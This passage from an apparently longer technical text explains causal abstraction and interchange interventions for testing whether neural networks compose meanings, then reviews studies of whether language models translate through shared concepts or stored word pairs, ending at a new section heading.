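A researcher can change one state in a network and observe the effect on other sentences, but this tests for composition only if the researcher has predicted the result. Causal abstraction is a way of making and checking such predictions. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the network might do its task, pairs the variables in that model with parts of the network, and makes matching changes to both. If matching changes always have matching effects, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

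### Swapping the name

Gareth Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates is small enough to work through. Suppose a network reads one of the hundred sentences and writes its meaning in English. A compositional hypothesis about the network has two intermediate variables, N for the person that the name contributes and P for the property that the predicate contributes:

name → N

predicate → P

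N and P → output

Researchers call this the high-level causal model. It also predicts what happens when a researcher sets a variable by hand, even if no input would produce that situation. If the input is "Harry is sad" and the researcher sets N to John, the output should become "John is sad".

An alignment pairs N and P with parts of the network, such as groups of neurons or directions in the residual stream. Researchers test it with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the causal model predicts the result.

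1. Run the network on a source sentence, "John is happy", and save the state aligned with N.
2. Run the network on a base sentence, "Harry is sad", but replace its state for N with the saved one.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model. N is now John and P is still sad, so the prediction is "John is sad".
4. Check whether the network writes "John is sad".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. If D is a set of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, then

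IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ network(b; h_N ← h_N(s)) = model(b; N ← N(s)) ]

Here h_N is the state aligned with N, the arrow marks a replacement, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. When the causal model has several variables, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable.

A composed process has one state for "John", whichever predicate follows. Copying that state into "Harry is sad" gives "John is sad", and the same swap works for any other pair of sentences, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. A list has only a state for the whole sentence. If the researcher mistakes that state for the name's and copies it, they copy the entire source sentence.

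| Base | Source | Prediction | Composed process | List | Irrelevant state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry is sad | John is happy | John is sad | John is sad | John is happy | Harry is sad |
| Harry is sad | John is sad | John is sad | John is sad | John is sad | Harry is sad |
| Harry is sad | Harry is happy | Harry is sad | Harry is sad | Harry is happy | Harry is sad |

The list gives the right answer only when the two sentences have the same predicate. Swapping a state that has nothing to do with the task leaves the output for the base sentence unchanged, which is right only when the names match. If the researcher draws both sentences at random, each kind of match happens one time in ten. If the researcher uses only pairs that differ in both name and predicate, the list and the irrelevant state both score zero. The baseline is much higher in a task with two equally common answers,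 where swapping an irrelevant state gives the right answer about half the time.

An interchange intervention changes what a state contains without damaging the state, so it also avoids Davies's counterexample, in which shared supply lines made a list break down the way a compositional theory would.

A researcher could also write a causal model for the list, with a single variable S for the whole sentence. Swapping S should turn the base sentence into the source sentence. The list passes this test, but so does the composed process if the researcher swaps both of its states together. A perfect score for the list model therefore doesn't count against composition, and the researcher can tell the two apart only by swapping the name alone.

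### Learning the alignment

Finding the state aligned with N is difficult because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network for "p and q". From the inputs x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

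h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

Suppose a researcher aligns h₁ with p and h₂ with q. A base input with p false and q true gives (h₁, h₂) = (−0.34, 0.94), and a source input with both true gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The causal model predicts "true", because p and q are both true after the copy.

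The alignment fails, but the network keeps p and q apart. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back, copies the first number and then restores the rotation, the network gives the predicted answer every time.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. It multiplies an activation h by a matrix Q and divides the result into parts:

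z = Qh = (z_N, z_P, z_rest)

It then replaces the base's z_N with the source's and rotates back:

h′ = Q⁻¹(z_N from the source, z_P and z_rest from the base)

The network continues from h′ as usual. Training adjusts Q until the network's outputs match the causal model's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes trying several sizes for a part such as z_N, keeping the best, and scoring it on swaps left out of training.

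Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In the first, a small network receives four items, w, x, y and z, and outputs whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. A causal model that computes each equality and then compares the two results reached an IIA of 100%. In the second, a language model receives two sentences that differ in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and outputs whether the first sentence entails the second. A causal model with one variable, for whether the first word entails the second, also reached 100%.

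The two perfect scores meant different things. When Geiger and colleagues tried to divide the aligned states further, they could not split the equality states into states for the individual items, but they could split the "entailment" state into one state for each word's identity. At that point the language model had only represented the two words together, and a later layer still had to compute how they were related.

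The same thing could happen in Evans's language. Suppose a network looks up its stored entries in its twelfth layer. At the third layer it has only the two words, so copying in the state for "John" has the same effect as typing "John". The network then looks up "John is sad" and answers correctly. A network that uses a list can therefore score 100% if the researcher swaps states before the lookup. To detect the list, the researcher has to repeat the swap at each layer and look for one where the name and the predicate no longer have separate states.

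### A map that makes the list pass

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method more generally, with any invertible function in place of the rotation Q. If researchers allow every invertible function, the list can pass the test at any layer.

Suppose the list keeps its hundred sentence states under arbitrary numbers, and the researcher's map gives each number a pair of labels. Four of the entries are:

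| State in the network | Sentence | Labels given by the map |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | Harry is sad | Harry, sad |
| 8 | Harry is happy | Harry, happy |
| 35 | John is sad | John, sad |
| 92 | John is happy | John, happy |

1. The base is "Harry is sad", state 61, and the source is "John is happy", state 92.
2. The map turns these states into (Harry, sad) and (John, happy).
3. Swapping the names gives (John, sad).
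4. The map turns (John, sad) back into state 35.
5. The network reads entry 35 and writes "John is sad", as predicted.

All 10,000 possible pairs work in the same way, so the list scores 100%. States 35 and 92 are both about John, but nothing in the network connects them. Only the map does, and it has a hundred entries of its own. In effect, the researcher has composed the new sentence outside the network and then selected the matching entry in the network.

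A rotation can't always make a list like this pass the test. Suppose each sentence state is a row of a hundred numbers, with a 1 in the sentence's own place and 0 everywhere else, and the network writes the sentence with the largest number. An obvious way to represent "Harry" is to average his ten sentence states, and likewise for "John". Replacing Harry's average with John's in the state for "Harry is sad" leaves 0.9 in the place for "Harry is sad" and puts 0.1 in the place for "John is sad". The network still writes the base sentence, and the score is 10%.

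No other rotation reaches 100% on such a list. For pairs that differ in both name and predicate, the number for the predicted sentence is at most 0.1 on average, while the numbers for the base and source sentences add up to 1 on average. The test can therefore detect this list because it allows only rotations.

### Any algorithm in any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that does the task if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations.

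1. One could list the possible inputs in order, as one can list all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Pimentel and colleagues relied on something like the second assumption when they argued that a model's vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can in practice produce nearly all their possible outputs.

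The proof relies on the fact that inputs can produce only a vanishingly small part of the possible activations. The map gives each activation that an input produces a new code in which each number alone identifies the input, so any number can serve as any variable. A swap then mixes two codes, usually into a combination that no input produces. The map sends this combination to an unused activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map runs the algorithm itself and then finds an activation that produces the same answer.

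For Evans's language, the theorem implies that a network with a hundred separate entries and a network with twenty reusable states both align perfectly with the compositional model. The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which can bend activation space as well as rotate it.

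They repeated the equality experiment with a small three-layer network. The score fell sharply at the third layer when the maps were rotations, but was close to perfect at every layer when the map was a reversible network. In a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

The next experiment used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. This causal model aligned perfectly with untrained language models of all four sizes when the map was a reversible network. The two smallest models do not learn the task even after full training.

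These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model does the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer reversible network got nearly perfect scores before and throughout training, so a high score does not by itself show that the model can do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

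In a third experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always have the same truth value but are computed through different intermediate steps. One network was trained to use the steps of the first formula, and another the steps of the second. Rotations gave a perfect score to the formula each network was trained on. The other formula scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. Reversible networks gave both formulas nearly perfect scores in both trained networks, which hid the difference that rotations had detected.

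### Limiting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) support this restriction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by arguing that later parts of a system can probably read information easily if it is available in linear form. They also knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form.

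Restricting the test to rotations can exclude genuine composition, though. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and represent each symbol by a direction and its position by a length. A network could combine names and predicates this way and still fail a test based on rotations. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can also learn part of the task.

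A more direct answer to the relabelling trick is to test the map on sentences that were not used to fit it. Suppose a researcher fits the map to eighty of the hundred sentences, with every name and predicate included at least once, and then tests swaps that should produce one of the other twenty. If the process is composed, the map already covers the state for the name and the state for the predicate, and only has to combine them. If it is a list with arbitrary numbers, nothing in the eighty entries determines which state goes with a held-out sentence such as "John is sad", so the map should do no better than chance.

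The researcher has to leave whole sentences out of training, not just pairs of sentences. Otherwise, a map with a hundred entries could learn every sentence from the training pairs and then pass the test on the remaining pairs.

Sutter and colleagues ran a related test with names. In their main experiment on the Pythia models, they trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names occurred in both sets. When they tested it on entirely different names, even a complex map no longer aligned the causal model with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. With the trained model, reversible networks still scored perfectly and rotations reasonably well. The original test had missed this difference between the trained and untrained models.

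Another option is to penalise complicated maps. A map needs log₂(100!), or about 525, bits to record which of a hundred arbitrary states belongs to which sentence. If a system instead has ten name states and ten predicate states, the map needs only 2 × log₂(10!), or about 44, bits to record which state belongs to which word. A researcher who preferred the shorter description would have good reason to call the second system composed and the first a list.

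Real activations are rarely so tidy, and the number of bits depends on which maps have short descriptions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes. They advise deciding case by case, and suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think that the model represents the relevant features linearly.

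### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of Sutter and colleagues' result. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some suitable class of maps, and they are willing to let that class include every invertible map. Even a very contrived map gives precise control over the network in principle, since it specifies which change produces each predicted effect. On this view, the hundred-entry list implements the compositional theory.

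But they distinguish a system implementing an algorithm from that algorithm being a good explanation of the system. We usually want to explain the behaviour we have recorded and also predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning. For example, a child may be able to tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the pairs, we would expect her to manage with arrows too. If she can't, we should revise our account of what she learned.

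Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit for the equality task that works out whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four items. It never works out whether the second pair matches, but a map can reconstruct this from the first result and the final answer. Many people would deny that such a circuit really uses the algorithm that judges each pair separately. The three authors trace that intuition to ideas about good explanation, not to any missing causal structure.

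Adding an eleventh name to Evans's language would show the difference. As with the new name in the French fragment, a composed process needs only one new state to handle the ten new sentences. The map for the relabelled list needs an entry for each of them, because its existing entries describe the original hundred sentences perfectly but can't be used to predict new ones.

The triviality result shows only that a perfect score obtained with an unrestricted map can't distinguish a list from a composed process, not that the two are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. Such success is much harder to attribute to the map.

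### When several explanations fit

Even without complicated maps, more than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

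They tried two strategies. The first was to search for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret what its neurons do. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations of each circuit. The second strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. Both algorithms they tried had an IIA of 100%, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

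Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring a single explanation, and asking only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for someone who wants to know whether a network has one state per name, because the competing explanations can differ on that point.

A swap can also succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping a subspace can produce this "interpretability illusion".

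- r is −1 for Harry and 1 for John, and it normally determines which name the network writes.
- c also records the name as −1 or 1, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- d is always 0, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. The network writes "John" if r + 3d is positive and "Harry" if it is negative.

Copying c or d alone from a sentence about John into one about Harry has no effect. But a researcher could instead swap the direction halfway between c and d. The base sentence, about Harry, has (c, d) = (−1, 0), and the source sentence, about John, has (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives (0, 1). Then r + 3d is −1 + 3 = 2, and the network writes "John". The swap has the predicted effect, although neither c nor d plays any part in the network's usual answer.

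According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. The second point has some force, since the diagonal direction does control the output. But as with ROME's edits, controlling the output isn't enough for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because c explains none of the answers the network normally gives.

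### Finding where an explanation fails

A single IIA score can also obscure where an explanation works. Li, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are comparisons between items in the input. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. DAS then found a state in the seventh layer that seemed to represent the final answer, but its IIA was only about 78%.

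To find out why, they drew a graph with inputs as points, and linked two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions. They then looked for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. In one large group, "a and b" was nearly always false, so the final answer was c, and a state that represented only c could be mistaken for the final answer. In most of the remaining inputs, "a and b" was true. This split suggested that the causal model was missing a variable, and repeating the procedure recovered the other intermediate steps.

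In Evans's language, the method would distinguish a list from an irrelevant state, which both score 10% in the first table. Swaps within the list work whenever two sentences share a predicate, so its graph splits into ten groups, one per predicate. The graph for the irrelevant state also splits into ten groups, but one per name. The method could also show that a network composes most sentences but stores a few, which an average score would obscure.

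In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures for scoring explanations of a system. They chose systems with well-understood explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer chip and a small transformer compiled from a known program, and wrote incorrect explanations for each. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the incorrect ones.

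In six further experiments, each with a deliberately hidden fault, IIA detected only two. It compares outputs, so it can miss errors in the steps between, and it doesn't check the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Their alternative, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. In simplified form,

error = average difference between (the causal model's values after an intervention) and (the values read from the network after a matching intervention)

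Some of the interventions put random noise into the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the noise changes the values read from the network, the error goes up. A version without the noise missed two of the six faults.

The noise would be useful for testing a network that has separate states for names and predicates but also stores whole sentences elsewhere. Swapping the name state might work, but adding noise to the stored sentences would change the answers and show that the compositional model was incomplete.

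For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a faulty explanation. Rarer faults take proportionally more interventions. If a network stored one of Evans's hundred sentences and composed the rest, a researcher would need about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of including at least one that should produce that sentence.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't exclude contrived maps, because it evaluates whichever map the researcher supplies, so the relabelled list could still pass. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter standard that requires every mechanism in the causal model to correspond to particular components of the network. For Evans's language, it wouldn't be enough for the swaps to produce the right results, because the rule that joins a name with a predicate would also need components of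 its own. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

### The same arrows with different labels

With these precautions, swapping states can give good evidence of composition. The evidence is strongest when a linear map fitted to some sentences also works on others, when the swap succeeds at each layer up to the one that joins name and predicate, when noise elsewhere has no effect, and when the same procedure fails on an untrained network. Relabelling can't pass such a test unless the stored states are already organised by name and predicate.

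None of this bears on whether the network relates words to truth conditions. In the causal model for Evans's language, the ten values of N were people and the ten values of P were properties. Replacing the people with English names for the network to write, and the properties with English phrases, would change neither the arrows nor the predicted output of any swap. The two causal models would therefore have the same IIA in every network, although one describes a truth theory and the other a recursive translation manual.

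This ambiguity remains in Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, where an intermediate state gets its content from its place between inputs and outputs that already have meanings. As with Budding's condition of semantic description, those meanings may come only from the network's users. Swaps could distinguish the two causal models only if the models predicted different outputs, for example if one had an extra variable for whether John is in fact happy.

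## When a model translates a word, does it use a stored pair or a shared concept?

To translate the German noun "Buch" into Italian, a model has to determine what the word stands for and which language the answer should be in. It could represent these separately and combine them, or store an answer for each combination.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, stated these possibilities as two hypotheses. The shared-concept hypothesis is that the model represents the concept of a book independently of any language, infers the output language from the prompt, and then finds the word for the concept in that language. The language-pair hypothesis is that the model's representation of a book is always tied to a particular language, so it needs a separate mapping for each pair of languages, such as one from "Buch" to "libro" and another from "Buch" to the French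 "livre".

The two hypotheses imply very different amounts of storage. Suppose a model has words for 10,000 concepts in each of ten languages. If it stores language pairs, each word needs an entry for each of the nine other languages, which makes 10 × 9 × 10,000 = 900,000 entries. If it uses a shared code for concepts, each word needs one link to the code and one link back, which makes 10 × 2 × 10,000 = 200,000 links. But the code could also be one of the ten languages. If the model translated everything through English, it would need links only between English and the other nine.

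| What the model stores | Links for ten languages | Extra links for an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair of languages | 900,000 | 200,000 |
| Links to and from a shared code | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Links to and from English | 180,000 | 20,000 |

Translating through a hub requires fewer stored entries than storing every word pair. This favours a hub of some kind, though not a language-neutral one in particular. The argument isn't decisive, because a model with seven billion weights may well have room for 900,000 entries.

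### English in the middle layers

Early evidence seemed to favour English as the hub. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models trained mainly on English text. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the correct answer, "花". In the final layer, "花" had the higher probability.

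Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training data. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first and then from English into the target language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, saw a similar pattern when a model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, but suggested that English serves as a bridge, much as people fall back on their native language.

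The logit lens can't distinguish between these readings because it can only produce tokens. It would decode even a language-neutral vector as some word, and in a model trained mainly on English, that word would probably be English.

A hub doesn't have to be English, though. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features for different languages, then language-specific ones in later layers, and models trained without any English had the same shared structure. A model trained mainly on English might still rely on English. Translation from Spanish to French could test this, using distinctions that English lacks. Spanish "saber" and "conocer" both become "know" in English, but French has separate verbs for them, "savoir" and "connaître".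 A model that translated through the English word alone would confuse the two.

### Turning a lemon into a book

Dumas and colleagues tested their hypotheses by patching activations. Their prompts contained five example translation pairs, such as "computer" and "ordinateur", followed by a new word and an opening quotation mark where its translation should go. The model's next token shows which translation it is producing. Many words have several correct translations, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all those listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

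The researchers began with two prompts that differed in source language, target language and concept. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied Llama 2 7B's residual stream at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

| Layers at which they copied | Most likely answer |
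|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the early layers the last position contains nothing specific to either translation, so copying it changes nothing. By layer 12 it contains the output language but not yet the concept, which the model still gets from the French word for "lemon" earlier in the prompt. From about layer 17 it contains both. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B the middle stage was less distinct, so the two steps may overlap more.

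This order is compatible with either hypothesis, since a model could fix the output language first and then look up the right pair. Another result from Dumas and colleagues is also compatible with both. They copied the states at "Buch" itself over those at the French word for "lemon", at one layer and all later ones. When the copying started at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

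To separate the hypotheses, they averaged. They wrote five prompts about the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They then put the average of the five vectors into the French-to-Chinese prompt. On the shared-concept hypothesis, the vector for a word in language i might be the sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ, so that

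average = (1/5) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/5) Σ lᵢ

If the model uses a shared concept, averaging its representations across languages keeps the concept part at full strength and blends the language parts. Dumas and colleagues expected that if the model used stored language pairs instead, the average would be a jumble that no mapping could use.

Averaging vectors across languages worked better than using a vector from a single language. As a control, averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same two languages brought no improvement. The gain from mixing languages also appeared in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The model could also write a definition of the concept from the averaged vector, and by an automatic measure of similarity these definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself.

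### A list that survives averaging

The averaging test is weaker than it looks, because some lists would pass it. Suppose the model does have a separate entry for each foreign word for "book", in a linear key-value store W like the one Meng and colleagues proposed for facts. The five keys kᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles, so they have nothing in common, but each retrieves the same vector v, which makes the model write the Chinese word. Then

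W((1/5) Σ kᵢ) = (1/5)(v + v + v + v + v) = v

The average retrieves the Chinese word at full strength. If some keys were unreliable, the average could do better than most individual keys. The test is therefore evidence only against lists whose entries interfere with one another, for example because the model can use only one mapping at a time.

The improvement may also have a more mundane explanation. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test at 26 checkpoints in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. Dumas's team had used simple nouns for drawable things, while Körner's team chose 256 pairs of concepts, with 398 different nouns, from a collection of human translations in many languages. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over 42 ordered pairs of other languages, and counted an answer as correct only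 if it matched the whole expected word.

For most pairs of languages, the model translated words at least as accurately with the averaged vector as it did normally. This was already true early in training, and Körner and colleagues found little sign that the model had built separate concept spaces for each language and later merged them. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese, and smaller still for Russian, the language the model had seen least.

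Native speakers then examined the answers, and some of the gains turned out to reflect an easier task rather than better translation. The French "avocat" means both a lawyer and an avocado. Without patching, the model wrote "avocado", and with patching it wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Few languages use one word for both, so the averaged vector already specified which sense was meant. With the Spanish "mañana", patching changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow", although both are correct. The unpatched model also copied the French "tour" unchanged, since it is also an English word, whereas the patched model wrote "tower".

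These findings weaken the support that the improvement gave to the shared-concept hypothesis, but the model still had to turn a vector made from other languages into the right English word. It did this less well for rare words. After patching, it almost never translated some of the rarest words correctly, and with French or Spanish as the input language, patching made the results for them worse. This would happen if the model had shared states for common words and separate entries for rare ones. It could also happen if the model's shared states for rare words were just inaccurate, which is closer to Körner and colleagues' explanation.

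### Learning Xhosa without translations

If a model translates using a stored list of word pairs, it should need paired text to learn new ones. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues tried to improve two models' translation from Xhosa, a South African language that neither handled well. They trained one copy of each model on 100 million tokens of matching Xhosa and English sentences, and another on 100 million tokens of unmatched text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one.

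| Xhosa to English | Before | After unmatched text | After matched sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |

Unmatched text produced 99% of the improvement in Llama and 73% in TinyAya. Text that didn't pair Xhosa words with English ones seems unlikely to have created a list of such pairs. But the models could already translate some Xhosa, so they had formed some links in their original training. The new text may have helped them recognise Xhosa words well enough to reach entries they already had, like Davies's imaginary person whose compartments were full before she heard the words. Brinton and colleagues leave open whether a model needs paired text in its original training.

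They also asked whether translation quality depends on the particular pair of languages. They fitted

score from S to T ≈ overall average + effect of S + effect of T

which has no term for the combination of S and T. It accounted for 93% of the variation between pairs in Llama and 88% in Aya-23-8B. If the models relied on stored pairs, one might expect them to do unusually well on languages that often appear side by side in their training text, and the formula would miss this. But a widely used language probably appears alongside most others, so a list of pairs might produce much the same pattern.

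### Separate heads for the word and the language

Each layer of a transformer has multiple attention heads. Each head separately computes which positions to read from and what to add to the residual stream. If the model represents the concept separately from the output language, different heads may carry them.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied this through copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. A model can copy text one token at a time, using heads that retrieve the token that came next the last time the text appeared. To find heads that copy whole words, they put a multi-token word, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), after a random string and then repeated the string. They tested which heads made the word's second token more likely just before the word was due to reappear. A head that promotes "ax" before the model has written "w" is probably carrying the whole word.

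In Llama 2 7B, disabling these concept heads made the model worse at finding translations, synonyms and antonyms but left it able to copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, writing "my comments on his lines" for "my comments to his lines" and leaving out a phrase. Paraphrase and translation can apparently use the same route.

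Swapping heads' outputs is more informative here than damaging the heads, because damage alone could mislead, as Davies's shared supply lines showed. Feucht's team took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The team also swapped the outputs of function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. When they put outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. So either the word or the output language could change while the other stayed the same. The separation isn't complete, since the same head ranked first in both groups in both Llama models.

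In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar division for whole sentences in 20 translation directions. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence to translate, then altered the examples. They either put the example translations into a mixture of languages, which hid the language to write in, or replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, which hid that the answer should mean the same as the original. For each head, they then replaced its output with its average output from unaltered prompts and measured how much more probable the correct next token became.

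Only about 1% of attention heads made a marked difference. The heads that restored the output language were mostly different from those that restored equivalence of meaning. When the top 5% of heads for each effect in Gemma-3-12B were listed, about 23% of each list also appeared on the other (13% of all heads on either list), compared with 5% expected for two random lists.

Lasnier and colleagues then gave the model a sentence with no examples and no instruction to translate, and added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads of each kind. The model translated about as well as when they instructed it to, but adding the outputs of only one kind was not enough. Combining equivalence vectors from one translation direction with language vectors from another reduced quality only a little. Wolof, which the model handles poorly, was an exception.

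These vectors are averages over many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of any one sentence. They make the model preserve the meaning of whatever sentence it is given, but they don't show how it represents that meaning. English was also the source or target in all 20 directions, so the transfer isn't evidence against English being the hub.

Brinton and colleagues have better evidence on both points. They measured how much more likely each head makes the correct translation when the model has read the matching source sentence rather than a different one. They covered all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Several heads were among the 20 most influential in every direction, including the 42 that don't involve English. Disabling the ten heads that most favoured correct translations also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language, so these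 heads do more than translate.

However, one head could carry a vector for a German word in one prompt and an unrelated vector for a French word in another, so two languages can use the same head without sharing a representation.

### One direction for "not"

To show that the code itself is shared, one has to compare the vectors, which Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, did for negation. They took 150 pairs of short sentences that differed only in whether they were negated, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference in activations:

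d = average of (activation in the negated sentence − activation in the positive one)

Adding a multiple of d to every token of a sentence should make the model translate the sentence as if it were negated, and subtracting it should remove a negation. A translation counted as a success only if the negation changed as predicted, the other content stayed the same and the output was in the right language.

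The direction taken from English sentences also worked for French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The effect was strong in most of the six models, although in the worst case the direction added a negation only 48% of the time. In three models tested on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which had not been used to find or tune the direction, it added negation in at least 86% of cases and removed it in at least 88%. Random directions typically had no effect.

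A linear list could explain even this, because subtracting the English entry might cancel the Hindi entry's output, but it wouldn't explain why the directions overlap. The directions for the four main languages had cosine similarities with each other of 0.48 to 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Any two keys in the imaginary list for "book" had a similarity of 0.

The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences without a word for "not", using words like "unwilling" instead. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68% of these translations, for example to "want". This suggests that the direction does more than insert or delete one English word. But the sentences used to find it had only one clause, so they can't show whether the model distinguishes the two readings of "Ce n'est pas le cas que Claudine dort et Robert dort", in which the negation covers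 either both clauses or only the first.

Negation may be unusual among function words. Körner and colleagues restricted their study to nouns partly because Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had found that models often represent function words in language-specific ways. This is unsurprising for a word like the French "à", which may have no single concept to share because it translates as "to", "at" or "in" depending on the phrase. For sentence structure, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese where the two languages share a grammatical process. This does not show that models share a representation of whole sentences across languages.

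Studies using sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found that a single feature could add or remove negation in several languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features that help with translation in general. It identified 22 features in each of two Gemma models that recurred across four combinations of languages, but in each model only one of the 22 improved translation in most of the 23 settings tested. A feature can therefore be active in many languages without having the same effect in all of them.

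### The opposite of small

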